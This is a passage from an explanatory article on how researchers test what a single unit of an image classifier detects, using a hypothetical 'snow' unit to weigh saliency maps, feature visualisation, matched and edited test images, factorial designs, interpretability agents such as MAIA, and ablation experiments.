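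Four of the five methods nevertheless gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the researchers had trained the network. The fifth, Deconvolution, did what a good method should do and gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for networks that had learned to use lightness. With the other four, a map that attributed the snow unit's response mainly to lightness might only mean that the photograph was bright.

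Training did make some difference to the maps. In the watermark experiment, it explained up to 33% of the variation when Clark and colleagues compared networks that had seen watermarks in balanced pictures with networks that had seen none. They studied whole networks that chose between two answers, so their figures may not hold for a single unit in a scene classifier. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used logical puzzles, for which researchers know what information a correct answer requires. They report that every saliency method they analysed missed some of that information in some scenarios.

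### How an algorithm draws a picture for a unit

Heat maps start from a photograph, in which snow and white already occur together. Feature visualisation avoids this by searching for the image x* that gives the highest output f(x) of a unit:

x* = arg max f(x)

There is usually no direct way to calculate this image, so the algorithm approaches it in small steps, a procedure called gradient ascent.

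1. Start with an image, typically random noise.
2. Run it through the network and calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would raise the unit's output.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The network's weights stay the same, and only the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* notes that the search generally finds a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, although a very different image may give a higher output. Different starting images can therefore lead to different results.

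The invented 3×3 filter from the beginning, with its double weight in the centre and its bias of −7, gives a simple example of the procedure. An even grey patch of 0.8 gives an output of 1.0. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the outer pixels to 0.9 and the centre to 1.0, and the output rises to 2.2. After the second step, every pixel has reached the maximum of 1.0, so the image is a plain white square with no grain, slope or sky. Its output is 3.0, compared with 1.7 for the patch of snow.

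In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) see the method's main advantage as separating what causes a unit's response from what merely correlates with the cause. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs with the rest of the face, so photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. An algorithm can draw eyes without a face. Likewise, it should draw skiers or fir trees for the snow unit only if they raise the unit's output.

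A synthetic image still includes everything that raises the unit's output. For the invented unit that adds up points for white, fine grain and a slope, the image would contain all three and might look very much like a snowy mountainside. Like the unit's top images, it would not show that two of the three are enough for a strong response.

### What researchers add to the picture

Without further constraints, the algorithm tends to produce noisy images that activate the unit but look like nothing in particular. Researchers therefore use regularisers, which steer the search towards images that look more natural. A common form is to maximise

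f(x) − λ R(x),

where R is large for images the researchers want to avoid, and λ sets how strongly to avoid them. R might measure, for instance, how sharply neighbouring pixels differ.

The choice of regulariser matters for snow because snow's grain consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels. A strong penalty could smooth away grain that the unit responds to, and a weak one could leave noise that looks like grain. The difference between a smooth white image and a grainy one might then come from the regulariser rather than the unit.

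*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also warns that hand-designed regularisers may introduce outside biases. It describes two newer methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which search for a prompt that makes an image generator produce a strongly activating picture. These pictures look more natural, but the paper argues that some information is inevitably lost between the picture and the prompt, and it proposes an alternative meant to prevent this. An image generator could also cause a problem for the snow unit, because it has learned from photographs in which white, grainy ground is often snow. It may well draw a ski slope for a unit that responds only to white grain, which would bring back the correlation that feature visualisation is supposed to remove.

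Researchers also have to choose which of several results to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity, including in an area known for responding to faces. The clearest face was not the image with the highest activation, so the paper recommends choosing examples by eye from several runs. Choosing by eye is reasonable when other evidence has established what the area responds to. For a unit with a disputed label, it would be circular, because a researcher who picks the image that looks most like snow is using the label to choose the evidence for it.

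### Can people predict a unit's response from these images?

If synthetic images show what a unit responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on the image classifier Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In their first experiment, ten people saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

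People were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images made by Olah and colleagues' method, and did little better than the 50% expected from guessing without reference images. They were right 92% of the time with ordinary photographs as references, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. When each person saw just one strongly activating image, they were right 64% of the time with synthetic images and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople.

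However, predicting a unit's response is easier than finding the right label for it. Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite ends of the unit's response range so that people could do as well as possible. For the snow unit, the choice might be between a ski slope and a dark kitchen. Someone who thought the unit detected white and someone who thought it detected snow would both correctly choose the slope. The 92% therefore does not show that people can use top images to tell which of the two labels is right.

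In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder task, meant to test whether people understood what causes a unit's response. They took a strongly activating photograph and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering a different place. People had to choose which copy would activate the unit more. The experiment involved 323 online workers, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts.

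| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Reference images of any kind helped people only slightly, and synthetic images had no clear advantage over the others. Simple rules that ignored the reference images also did fairly well. For example, choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was right 63% of the time. Synthetic images may isolate the causes of a response, as Olah and colleagues claim, but people did not benefit much from that here. Results varied between units, and people did very well with one that apparently responded to something yellow and black.

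Zimmermann and colleagues point out that squares of a fixed size cannot precisely cover the most important part of a picture. A square also usually hides an object's colour, texture and shape together. Snow would be a partial exception, because the researchers filled each square with the average colour of the pixels it covered. On an open snowfield, this would remove the grain but leave the patch nearly white. The change would hardly affect a unit that responded to whiteness, but it should reduce the activation of a unit that responded to grain. The published results are averaged over many units, so they do not show whether this happened.

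### Synthetic images and photographs take different paths

Some of the same researchers then compared how each layer of an ordinary Inception-V1 responds to synthetic images and to photographs (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, *Don't trust your eyes*). They used synthetic images made for units in the last layer, because each of those units stands for a known category, such as "cat". If a synthetic image captures what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats.

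Geirhos and colleagues set their similarity scale so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different categories. Synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, where the synthetic image of a cat resembled photographs of cats no more than a photograph of an airplane did. The similarity increased only in the last third. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

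A white, grainy synthetic image might therefore activate the snow unit through a different combination of earlier units than real snow does. This is uncertain because the test used units in the last layer of an object classifier, while the snow unit is in an earlier layer of a scene classifier.

Geirhos and colleagues also urge caution for a mathematical reason: we can know where a function reaches its maximum and still know little about its values elsewhere. For example, the invented units in this table have the same synthetic image, but A responds to white and B to snow.

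| Picture | Output of unit A | Output of unit B |
|---|---|---|
| White, grainy synthetic image | 10 | 10 |
| Black image | 0 | 0 |
| Sunlit snow | 8 | 8 |
| Whitewashed wall | 8 | 0 |
| Snow in blue shade | 1 | 7 |

Suppose a viewer has the images that activate a unit most and least, and knows the outputs they produce. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method using only this information can guarantee a better prediction for a new picture than guessing halfway between the two outputs. Stronger guarantees require detailed prior knowledge of the function the unit computes. This is a worst-case result. Trained units may usually behave more regularly, which would fit Borowski and colleagues' finding that participants did much better than chance with synthetic images.

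Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that units had misleading synthetic images, with almost no change in the networks' accuracy on photographs. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, replaced the top images of all the units in one layer of AlexNet, and its accuracy fell by less than half a percent. So a network's good performance on photographs does not guarantee that a unit's synthetic images or top images are reliable guides to that unit. There is no reason to suspect, however, that anyone tampered with the snow unit's network.

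### If the synthetic image is white and grainy

Suppose the algorithm draws a white, fine-grained surface for the snow unit, with no slopes, trees or people. We can compare this image with what we would expect under each of the five candidate labels.

| Candidate | Expected synthetic image |
|---|---|
| White | White, perhaps with leftover noise that looks like grain |
| Bright | Very light, possibly white |
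| Smooth or fine-grained | Very little pattern or a fine one, in a colour that may not matter |
| Winter scene | Slopes, firs or people in thick coats, with or without snow |
| Snow | White with a fine grain |

The image would show that a surface like this can strongly activate the unit without the rest of a winter scene. That would be fairly good evidence against "winter scene", but the image would fit the other four labels. Even an excellent snow detector might produce it, because snow seen up close is mostly white grain.

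It would not show whether the unit needs both the white and the grain, how strongly it responds to a painted wall, or whether it responds to snow that looks blue or orange. It also would not show how later layers use the unit's output. A plain white image would suggest more clearly that the unit detects white, provided that optimisation produced it from several starting points and with regularisers that allow grain. A set of images with drifts and snow-covered branches in several tints would suggest that the unit detects snow.

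Defenders of feature visualisation don't claim that one image settles such questions. Olah and colleagues, as Geirhos and colleagues quote them, wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue that synthetic images and attribution together establish a causal link between curves and the units they studied, and treat this as one line of evidence among several. Curves are an easier case than snow in one respect. Because a curve is a shape, a synthetic image can show one without the colours and surfaces that accompany curves in photographs, whereas an image of snow without its colour and surface would show almost nothing.

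Critics of feature visualisation still see a use for it. Zimmermann and colleagues write on the project page for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that feature visualisations undoubtedly have an important place, but that people need realistic expectations of them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore possible explanations, not to confirm one, and always together with other methods, including photographs. A white, grainy synthetic image for the snow unit would be a good reason to test the unit on photographs of white, grainy things other than snow.

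## Which test images would separate snow from its colour, texture and setting?

A photograph of a salt flat is a matched counterexample for the snow unit. It shows something white and grainy that is not snow, so it has the suspected confound without the concept, and it otherwise resembles a photograph of snow as closely as possible. A picture of orange snow is the opposite kind of counterexample, because it keeps the concept and drops the confound. Researchers can search for such pictures, edit existing photographs, draw simple patterns or use an image generator.

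### What each label predicts

The table gives the response that each of the five candidate labels predicts for some useful pictures.

| Picture | White | Bright | Smooth or fine-grained | Winter scene | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt flat, white sand, cloud, foam or paper | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| Ski slope at sunset | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| Ski slope in blue shade | Low | Low | High | High | High |
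| Dirty snow in a car park | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Tray of snow in a kitchen | High | High | High | Low | High |
| Ski slope in summer, with lifts but no snow | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Heap of large white pebbles | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Yellow wall in full sun | Low | High | High | Low | Low |
| Black sand | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

The white things in the first row are the obvious place to start. A strong response to all of them would count heavily against "snow" but would not show whether the unit responds to white, brightness or a smooth surface. The pebbles, the yellow wall and the black sand help separate those three.

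A photograph of a ski slope at sunset can separate "snow" from "white" because the snow looks orange, but a filter that detects winter scenes could also respond to it. Cropping the photograph to the snow removes most of the setting and leaves an orange, fine-grained surface. A filter for snow and a filter for fine-grained texture should both respond strongly to that surface, so the crop needs to be compared with a similar texture that isn't snow, such as sand in the same orange light.

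The pictures also have to match in sharpness, contrast, and the size and position of the white area. Snow often fills the lower half of a photograph, while a sheet of paper might fill the whole frame or a tenth of it. If researchers average the unit's activation map, a larger white area raises the score by itself. Using the map's peak instead reduces this problem, but the other properties still have to match.

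A scene network was probably trained on very few images of snow in kitchens, so a weak response to the tray of snow could mean that the unit detects snow only in its usual surroundings. In that case "snow" would be too broad a label, but "winter scene" would be correct only if the unit also responded to the ski slope in summer.

### Separating the effect of colour from the effect of snow

Suppose researchers collect many pictures of each of four kinds and average a unit's activation over each kind. These averages are invented.

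| | Snow | Sand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Orange-lit snow, brown sand | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Statisticians call this a factorial design, because it includes every combination of the two factors, colour and material. It gives three results:

colour effect = ½ [(10 − 3) + (8 − 1)] = 7

snow effect = ½ [(10 − 8) + (3 − 1)] = 2

interaction = (10 − 8) − (3 − 1) = 0

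The interaction is how much the snow effect depends on colour. Here it is zero, because snow adds 2 whether the ground is white or not. White adds 7, so the unit responds much more strongly to white sand than to orange-lit snow. "White" describes this unit better than "snow", although its top images might all show snow, since white snow gives the highest average. An ideal snow detector might average 10 for both kinds of snow and 1 for both kinds of sand, giving a snow effect of 9 and a colour effect of 0.

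Orange-lit snow and brown sand differ in colour as well as material, though, so the 2-point difference between them might not be due to the snow. A better comparison would be snow and pale sand photographed under the same orange lamp, and then under the same white one.

Even with perfectly matched colours, the remaining 2 points need not mean that the unit detects snow. Snow and sand also differ in grain, and the unit may respond more strongly to the grain of snow.

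### Adding texture

Adding texture as a third factor doubles the number of kinds of picture to eight. Wind-packed crust could serve as the smooth white snow, and the pictures without snow could show sand for a grainy texture and card for a smooth one. The table gives invented averages for two units.

| Colour and texture | Unit A, snow | Unit A, not snow | Unit B, snow | Unit B, not snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
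| White, grainy | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| White, smooth | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Orange, grainy | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Orange, smooth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two units have the same average effects of 4 for colour, 4 for texture and 1 for snow. In unit B, white and grain each add to the response independently, so either one alone gives a moderate response, while unit A needs both. White adds 8 points to unit A's response to a grainy surface and nothing to its response to a smooth one, so the interaction between colour and texture is 8. The right label for unit A is "white and grainy". A researcher who published only the average effects would miss the interaction, and so would one who tested the unit on white paper and orange sand but not on white sand.

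Rectification can create an interaction by itself. Suppose whiteness and grain each add 8 to a unit's total and the bias is −7. The total is 9 for a white, grainy surface, 1 for a surface with only one of the two properties, and −7 for a surface with neither. The interaction in these totals is (9 − 1) − (1 − (−7)) = 0. Rectification changes the −7 to 0, so the interaction becomes (9 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 7. Researchers should therefore measure the interaction both before and after rectification. The totals show how the unit combines its inputs, but later layers receive the rectified output, which in this example is close to that of a "white and grainy" detector.

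### Why ordinary photographs are weak evidence

Researchers could also try to estimate these effects from ordinary photographs with a regression, which divides each activation into a part due to colour and a part due to snow. The trouble is that snow and white usually occur together. If their correlation is r, then the variance of each estimated effect, compared with a collection in which they are uncorrelated, grows by a factor of

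1 / (1 − r²).

The variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, at a correlation of 0.9, and about 50 at a correlation of 0.99.

An invented collection of 200 photographs shows where the precision goes. Half of the photographs show snow and half show something white.

| | White | Not white |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 95 | 5 |
| No snow | 5 | 95 |

The correlation between colour and snow is 0.9, and only ten of the photographs have one property without the other. Suppose the unit's activations for pictures of the same kind have a standard deviation of 3, and that the effects of colour and snow add up. With 50 pictures of each of the four kinds, the 95% margin of error on the snow effect would be about 0.8. With the collection in the table, it is about 1.9, so an estimated effect of 2 is barely distinguishable from zero. Matching the precision of the 200 balanced pictures would take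 more than 1,000 pictures in the table's proportions.

A large enough collection can make up for this loss of precision, but more photographs of the same sort would not fix a second problem. The five photographs of snow that is not white are probably of sunsets and shaded slopes, and the five of white things without snow may all have been taken indoors. The two groups therefore differ in light and setting as well as in snow.

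### Labels confirmed on new photographs

Despite these problems, new photographs are a good check against choosing a label that fits the pictures used to choose it better than it fits the unit. For this reason, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends testing labels on data that was not used to choose them.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test. The researchers trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene and studied the 64 units of a late, fully connected layer. For each unit, software compared photographs that activated it strongly with those that activated it weakly or not at all, then proposed a label from a hierarchy of about two million concepts. The researchers searched Google Images for each label and collected up to 200 pictures, using 80% to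 confirm the label and keeping 20% for a statistical test.

A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit, regardless of how often other pictures did. Twenty labels were confirmed. In the statistical test, 19 of the units with these labels responded significantly more strongly to pictures found for their own label than to pictures found for other labels. The table gives the test results for four of them.

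| Label | Own pictures that activate the unit | Other pictures that activate it | Average activation, own | Average activation, other | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 91.5% | 28.9% | 4.17 | 0.67 | below 0.00001 |
| Central reservation | 97.5% | 85.4% | 7.43 | 3.71 | below 0.00001 |
| Slope | 91.4% | 68.9% | 1.59 | 1.37 | 0.021 |
| Building | 81.0% | 73.4% | 2.08 | 1.81 | 0.10 |

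The percentages probably count every picture with an activation above zero, although according to the 2023 paper they count only pictures that reach at least 80% of a unit's maximum activation. For the "crosswalk" unit, that threshold is 8.72. If 91.5% of the pictures reached it, their average activation would be at least 8.0, but it is 4.17. A follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, repeats the example without the threshold.

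The table also shows why researchers should report an effect size as well as a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the unit did not distinguish the two groups, and it depends on the number of pictures as well as the size of the difference. The test statistic for "slope" implies that a randomly chosen picture of a slope activates the unit more than a randomly chosen other picture only about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. "Central reservation" has a far smaller p-value and a figure of about 78%, but most pictures of other things activate that unit too.

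Testing many units also produces false positives. If none of the 512 units in the snow unit's layer responded differently to snow, about 26 would still pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the 20 tests of 2023, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and 17 labels pass instead of 19. A researcher who had chosen the snow unit in advance would need to correct only for the comparisons made on that unit.

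None of this controls for colour or texture, because Dalal and colleagues compared each label's pictures with those found for the other labels, without matching them for either. If "snow" had been one of the labels, a search would have returned mostly white snow, and those pictures would have been compared with pictures of teapots, wardrobes and skyscrapers. A unit that responds to any white ground could easily have passed.

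The "crosswalk" unit shows how useful closer matches can be as test images. Pictures from searches for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant" also activated it, and Dalal and colleagues suspect that it responds to other parts of a road. They had these closer matches only because some of their labels happened to be related. They also acknowledge that colours, contrasts and the position of lines may activate units.

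The 2024 study applied the same test to labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4, again with unmatched pictures. Only 8 units had a confirmed CLIP-Dissect label and 27 a confirmed GPT-4 label. All 8 CLIP-Dissect labels and 25 of the 27 GPT-4 labels then passed the statistical test at the 0.05 level. New photographs can therefore eliminate many labels, but a pass is weak evidence that a unit isn't responding to a confound that nearly always accompanies the concept.

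### Edited photographs and control edits

Editing a photograph avoids much of the search for a matching image, because the original can be used for comparison. Recolouring the snow orange, for example, leaves the trees, the camera and the shape of the slope the same. Comparing photographs with their edited versions also takes fewer photographs than comparing unrelated ones. If the activations before and after the edit have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average difference is a fifth of what it would be with unrelated photographs.

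However, an edit rarely changes only one thing. Tinting bright snow, for example, usually darkens it too, so a unit that responds to brightness will look like one that responds to white. Brightness, as defined for the greyscale conversion, depends on the red, green and blue values, each of which can be at most 1. Snow with all three values at 0.95 cannot become orange at the same brightness, because even with red at its maximum, green and blue cannot be lowered enough. Snow with all three at 0.80 can become a pale orange, with values of 1.00, 0.77 and 0.50, and keep its brightness of 0.80.

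The remedy is a control edit, which introduces the same side effects without the change under test.

| Edit | What it tests | What else may change | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tint the snow orange | Whether the unit needs white | The snow gets darker | Darken the snow by the same amount without tinting it |
| Smooth away the grain | Whether the unit needs grain | Edges blur and contrast falls | Smooth the snow, then add back grain of the original strength |
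| Replace the snow with white sand | Whether the unit needs snow | Seams appear, and software may alter the trees | Replace the snow with different snow |
| Paste snow into a kitchen | Whether the unit needs a winter setting | The patch has hard edges and odd shadows | Paste a piece of the same worktop in the same outline |

Suppose a filter's activation is 10 on a photo of a ski slope, 6 when the snow is replaced with white sand, and 8 when it is replaced with different snow. Editing the image accounts for 2 of the 4 points lost with sand, so the snow effect is the remaining 2.

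*Letting the neural code speak* used a similar control to test verbal labels for monkey visual neurons. It generated pictures from each label, rotated and otherwise transformed them, and ranked the best versions against ordinary photographs by a model's prediction of the neuron's response. Choosing the best of several versions can make almost any picture look effective, so the study also put randomly chosen photographs through the same transformations to show how much of the response the transformations and selection could explain. These photographs did not come from the image generator, so they control less well for peculiarities of generated pictures.

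### Simple patterns

Researchers can control colour and texture most precisely by generating the images from a formula. For the snow unit, they might fill a square with speckle and vary its whiteness, grain size and contrast in small steps. These images contain no slopes or trees that could affect the result, but the unit might hardly respond to them.

In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019), Entezari and Bair tested how well this works for blur. They showed AlexNet 362 pictures, made from 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations, each at seven levels of blur. The shapes were grey on a black background, and neurophysiologists had already used a similar set on monkeys. Under a lax rule, a unit counted as selective for blur if its strongest response came at an intermediate level and its average response at that level was higher than its averages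 at both no blur and the most blur. Under a strict rule, that average also had to exceed the unit's highest single response at either extreme.

In the second convolutional layer, 28 of the 256 units met the lax rule and 7 met the strict one. Entezari and Bair then looked at the patches of real photographs that activated these units most. For the three units with the clearest results, the patches were out of focus. Among the other units that met the strict rule, one often responded most to gradual shading and another to a boundary between a blurred region and a sharp one. Testing with simple shapes had therefore found units that responded to related features in real photographs, but had not shown exactly which features activated each unit.

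Tests with the shapes also missed many units. Entezari and Bair inspected all 256 units by eye and judged that 36 responded mainly to boundaries between blurred and sharp regions. Their rules had not detected most of these units. One that they missed preferred small red things against a plain whitish background. The shapes were grey, so they could not have revealed this preference.

Another unit, in the third layer, met the strict rule but preferred blank regions. Entezari and Bair note that blank and blurred regions are hard to tell apart. Smooth snow, an out-of-focus wall and an empty white square would be similarly hard to tell apart.

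Simple patterns activate units less strongly in later layers. In the second layer, the shapes activated the mostly colour-blind half of the units to about a third of their average maximum on photographs. In the last two layers, the figure was below 10%. The snow unit is in a late convolutional layer, so a weak response to a white speckled square would not show that white has no effect on it, because its response might also depend on something the square lacks. A researcher should check that some pattern can activate the unit to a reasonable share of its response to real snow before comparing the patterns.

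### Generated images

Image generators can produce pictures that are more realistic than speckled squares and easier to vary than photographs. A researcher can generate a hundred pictures of snow in orange light and a hundred of sand in orange light by changing only one word of the prompt.

*CoSy* uses generated pictures to score a unit's label, but it makes a different comparison. It gives the label to an image generator, shows the resulting pictures to the network and compares the unit's responses with its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs. It reports two scores. The first, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph. The second divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of the control activations:

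score = (average for generated pictures − average for control photographs) / standard deviation of the control activations

The researchers checked the method on units in the final layers of four networks, where each unit stands for a known category. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same category, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. So the method can detect a completely wrong label, but this check doesn't show whether it can rule out a partly correct one, such as "white" for a unit that responds to snow.

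Suppose the unit from the factorial example, which responds mainly to white, has an average activation of 1 on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. Generated pictures of white snow average 10 and score 4.5, while those of white sand average 8 and score 3.5. "Snow" is the higher-scoring label, although most of the response comes from the colour.

The label "white" may do even worse, because image generators can struggle with abstract requests such as "white objects", as *CoSy* notes. If the generator drew white mugs on coloured tables and these averaged 4, the score would be only 1.5. *CoSy* found a similar problem with MILAN, a method that writes free-form descriptions of units, including "white areas" and "nothing". On two networks trained on Places365, MILAN's labels had an average AUC of 0.56 and 0.65, while those from CLIP-Dissect scored 0.82 and 0.92. *CoSy* attributes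 much of MILAN's low score to the difficulty of drawing such descriptions. It also argues that a good label should be easy for people to understand, but "white areas" is easy to understand even if a generator cannot illustrate it well.

*LINE* continues to use this method, with control photographs from ImageNet or Places365. Researchers could make it much more useful for the snow unit with a small change, comparing generated snow with generated sand of the same colour and grain instead of with random photographs. The AUC should then be close to 0.5 for a unit that responded only to whiteness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that both of *CoSy*'s scores fail the paper's checks for labels that are too broad or too narrow, which is another reason to choose the comparison pictures carefully.

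Researchers also need to check the generated images. A prompt for "white sand in winter light" may produce sand that looks like snow, and a prompt for orange snow may also produce a setting sun. People who do not know the unit's activations could remove the failed images, and software could measure the colour and grain of the rest.

### Agents that design their own tests

Choosing these pictures by hand for 512 units would take a long time. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that uses a vision-language model to automate much of this work. MAIA writes short programs that can fetch the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, generate or edit pictures, and measure the unit's response to them. It then uses the results to revise its hypothesis about what the unit does, and runs further tests.

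The researchers tested MAIA on 85 artificial units whose correct descriptions were known. Some units responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. People compared pairs of descriptions with the correct one, and preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and to a human expert's 53% of the time. However, these units detected whole concepts, so none could respond to white sand as if it were snow because of its colour.

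For real units, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether MAIA's descriptions predicted activations on new pictures. A language model wrote requests for seven pictures that fitted a description and seven neutral ones. For the description "intricate masks", the fitting pictures included a Venetian mask, and the neutral ones included a red bus and a field of flowers. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's and often about as well as those of human experts. But a red bus is a poor control for a mask, as a teapot is for snow, because it isn't matched in colour, texture or setting.

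Another experiment, more relevant to the label "winter scene", used an 18-layer network trained on generated pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared against its own kind of background. The researchers gave MAIA 50 informative units and asked it to find those that responded to a breed whatever the background. It chose 22, and a simple classifier using only these was right 83.7% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for a classifier using 22 random units. The top-activating pictures MAIA received all came from the biased collection, so its own experiments apparently helped it separate the animal from the setting. Separating snow from white is harder because both occupy the same pixels.

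Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs human supervision. It sometimes looks for evidence that supports its first idea, or draws conclusions from too few pictures. The image software also did not always follow MAIA's requests. Requests to remove something failed more often than requests to replace it, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements. For a snow test, "replace the snow with grass" would probably work better than "remove the snow".

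A later agent, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), deals with part of the first problem by testing its own conclusion before finishing. In one example, it concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears partly by an educational setting. It then generated images of teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere, and measured the classifier's score for each. If the scores are too similar, the agent looks for another explanation. In this case the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bears, and the agent revised its idea. It can repeat the process up to ten times, but usually stops after two to four.

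Both sets of pictures show the same kind of object, so this is much closer to a matched comparison than a mask and a red bus are. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models that they had built to rely on some attribute, such as an object's colour, its material or the background. They report that checking its own conclusions consistently improved the agent's performance. The agent also found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

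For the snow unit, though, the comparison would cover only half of the factorial design. The agent would generate white snow and orange snow, find averages of 10 and 3, and correctly conclude that colour matters. It would not generate white sand, because the final check always keeps the named object in the picture. Tests on the 130 models could not reveal this gap, because each model gave a low score whenever its object was missing. None responded strongly to the attribute alone, as a whiteness unit would respond to white sand. Li and colleagues also studied the outputs of whole models, not single units.

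Researchers still use agents of this kind. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version of MAIA that labels visual concepts and must conclude after 25 rounds. A compact version of its instructions, for smaller models, recommends making one to three requests or edits at a time. This is sensible for exploration but produces too few pictures for a factorial test. With three pictures of each of four kinds and activations with a standard deviation of 3, the margin of error would be about 3.4 on the snow effect and 6.8 on the interaction. The agent would have to repeat the same comparison over many rounds and pool the results to detect a snow effect of 2.

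## What does switching the unit off show?

Test images show what a unit responds to, but not whether the network uses that response. To find out, researchers use ablation: they set the unit's output to zero and measure how the network's answers change. Bau and colleagues ablated the snow unit. Their result is good evidence that the unit helps the network recognise ski resorts, but much weaker evidence that it detects snow.

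### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues set units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero, without changing or retraining the rest of the network. They then measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes. They used balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

They ranked the 512 units by how much accuracy the network lost on training photographs when each was removed. The top four were the "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree" units. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on photographs held back from training, so a unit that had ranked highly by luck could not inflate the result.

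| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

These percentages make the damage look smaller than it is. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognised about 63 of the 100 held-out ski resorts, compared with about 28 without the four units and about 7 without the twenty.

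Ski resorts are a typical case. When Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for each of the 365 classes, removing a class's own 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0%. Removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average.

Switching off the 20 ski-resort units also made the network worse at recognising other scenes. Accuracy over all classes fell by 0.7 points, and one class out of 365 can account for at most 0.27 points of that, even if the network went from recognising every ski resort to recognising none. Knowing which other scenes lost accuracy would help to settle what the units detect.

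### In what sense the detection is "not spurious"

Bau and colleagues conclude that the units' object detection "is not spurious: each unit is important to a specific set of classes". The experiment supports the claim about importance. Whether it also supports "not spurious" depends on what "spurious" means. Early in the paper, they ask whether a unit that activates on trees reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role in the network. Ablation answers that question, because removing a unit that the network did not use would not reduce its accuracy.

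But the link between snow and the unit's response could also be spurious, and ablation doesn't test that link, because it changes only what happens after the unit has responded. Most photographs of ski resorts contain large white areas, so a network with a whiteness unit would probably learn to use it for ski resorts, and would lose accuracy without it. The same is true of a unit that responds to fine grain or to winter scenes. Since we would expect a drop under any of these labels, the drop from 81.4% to 64.0% is almost no evidence for one over another.

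### Which losses would separate snow from white?

A more useful test would measure the unit's effect on white scenes without snow and on snowy scenes that are not white. Places365 has no class for snow in coloured light, so researchers would have to sort its ski resort photographs by the colour of the snow.

Suppose a simplified network computes the score for each class by multiplying each unit's output by a weight and adding the results. Setting a unit to zero then lowers the score for the correct class by the unit's output times its weight for that class.

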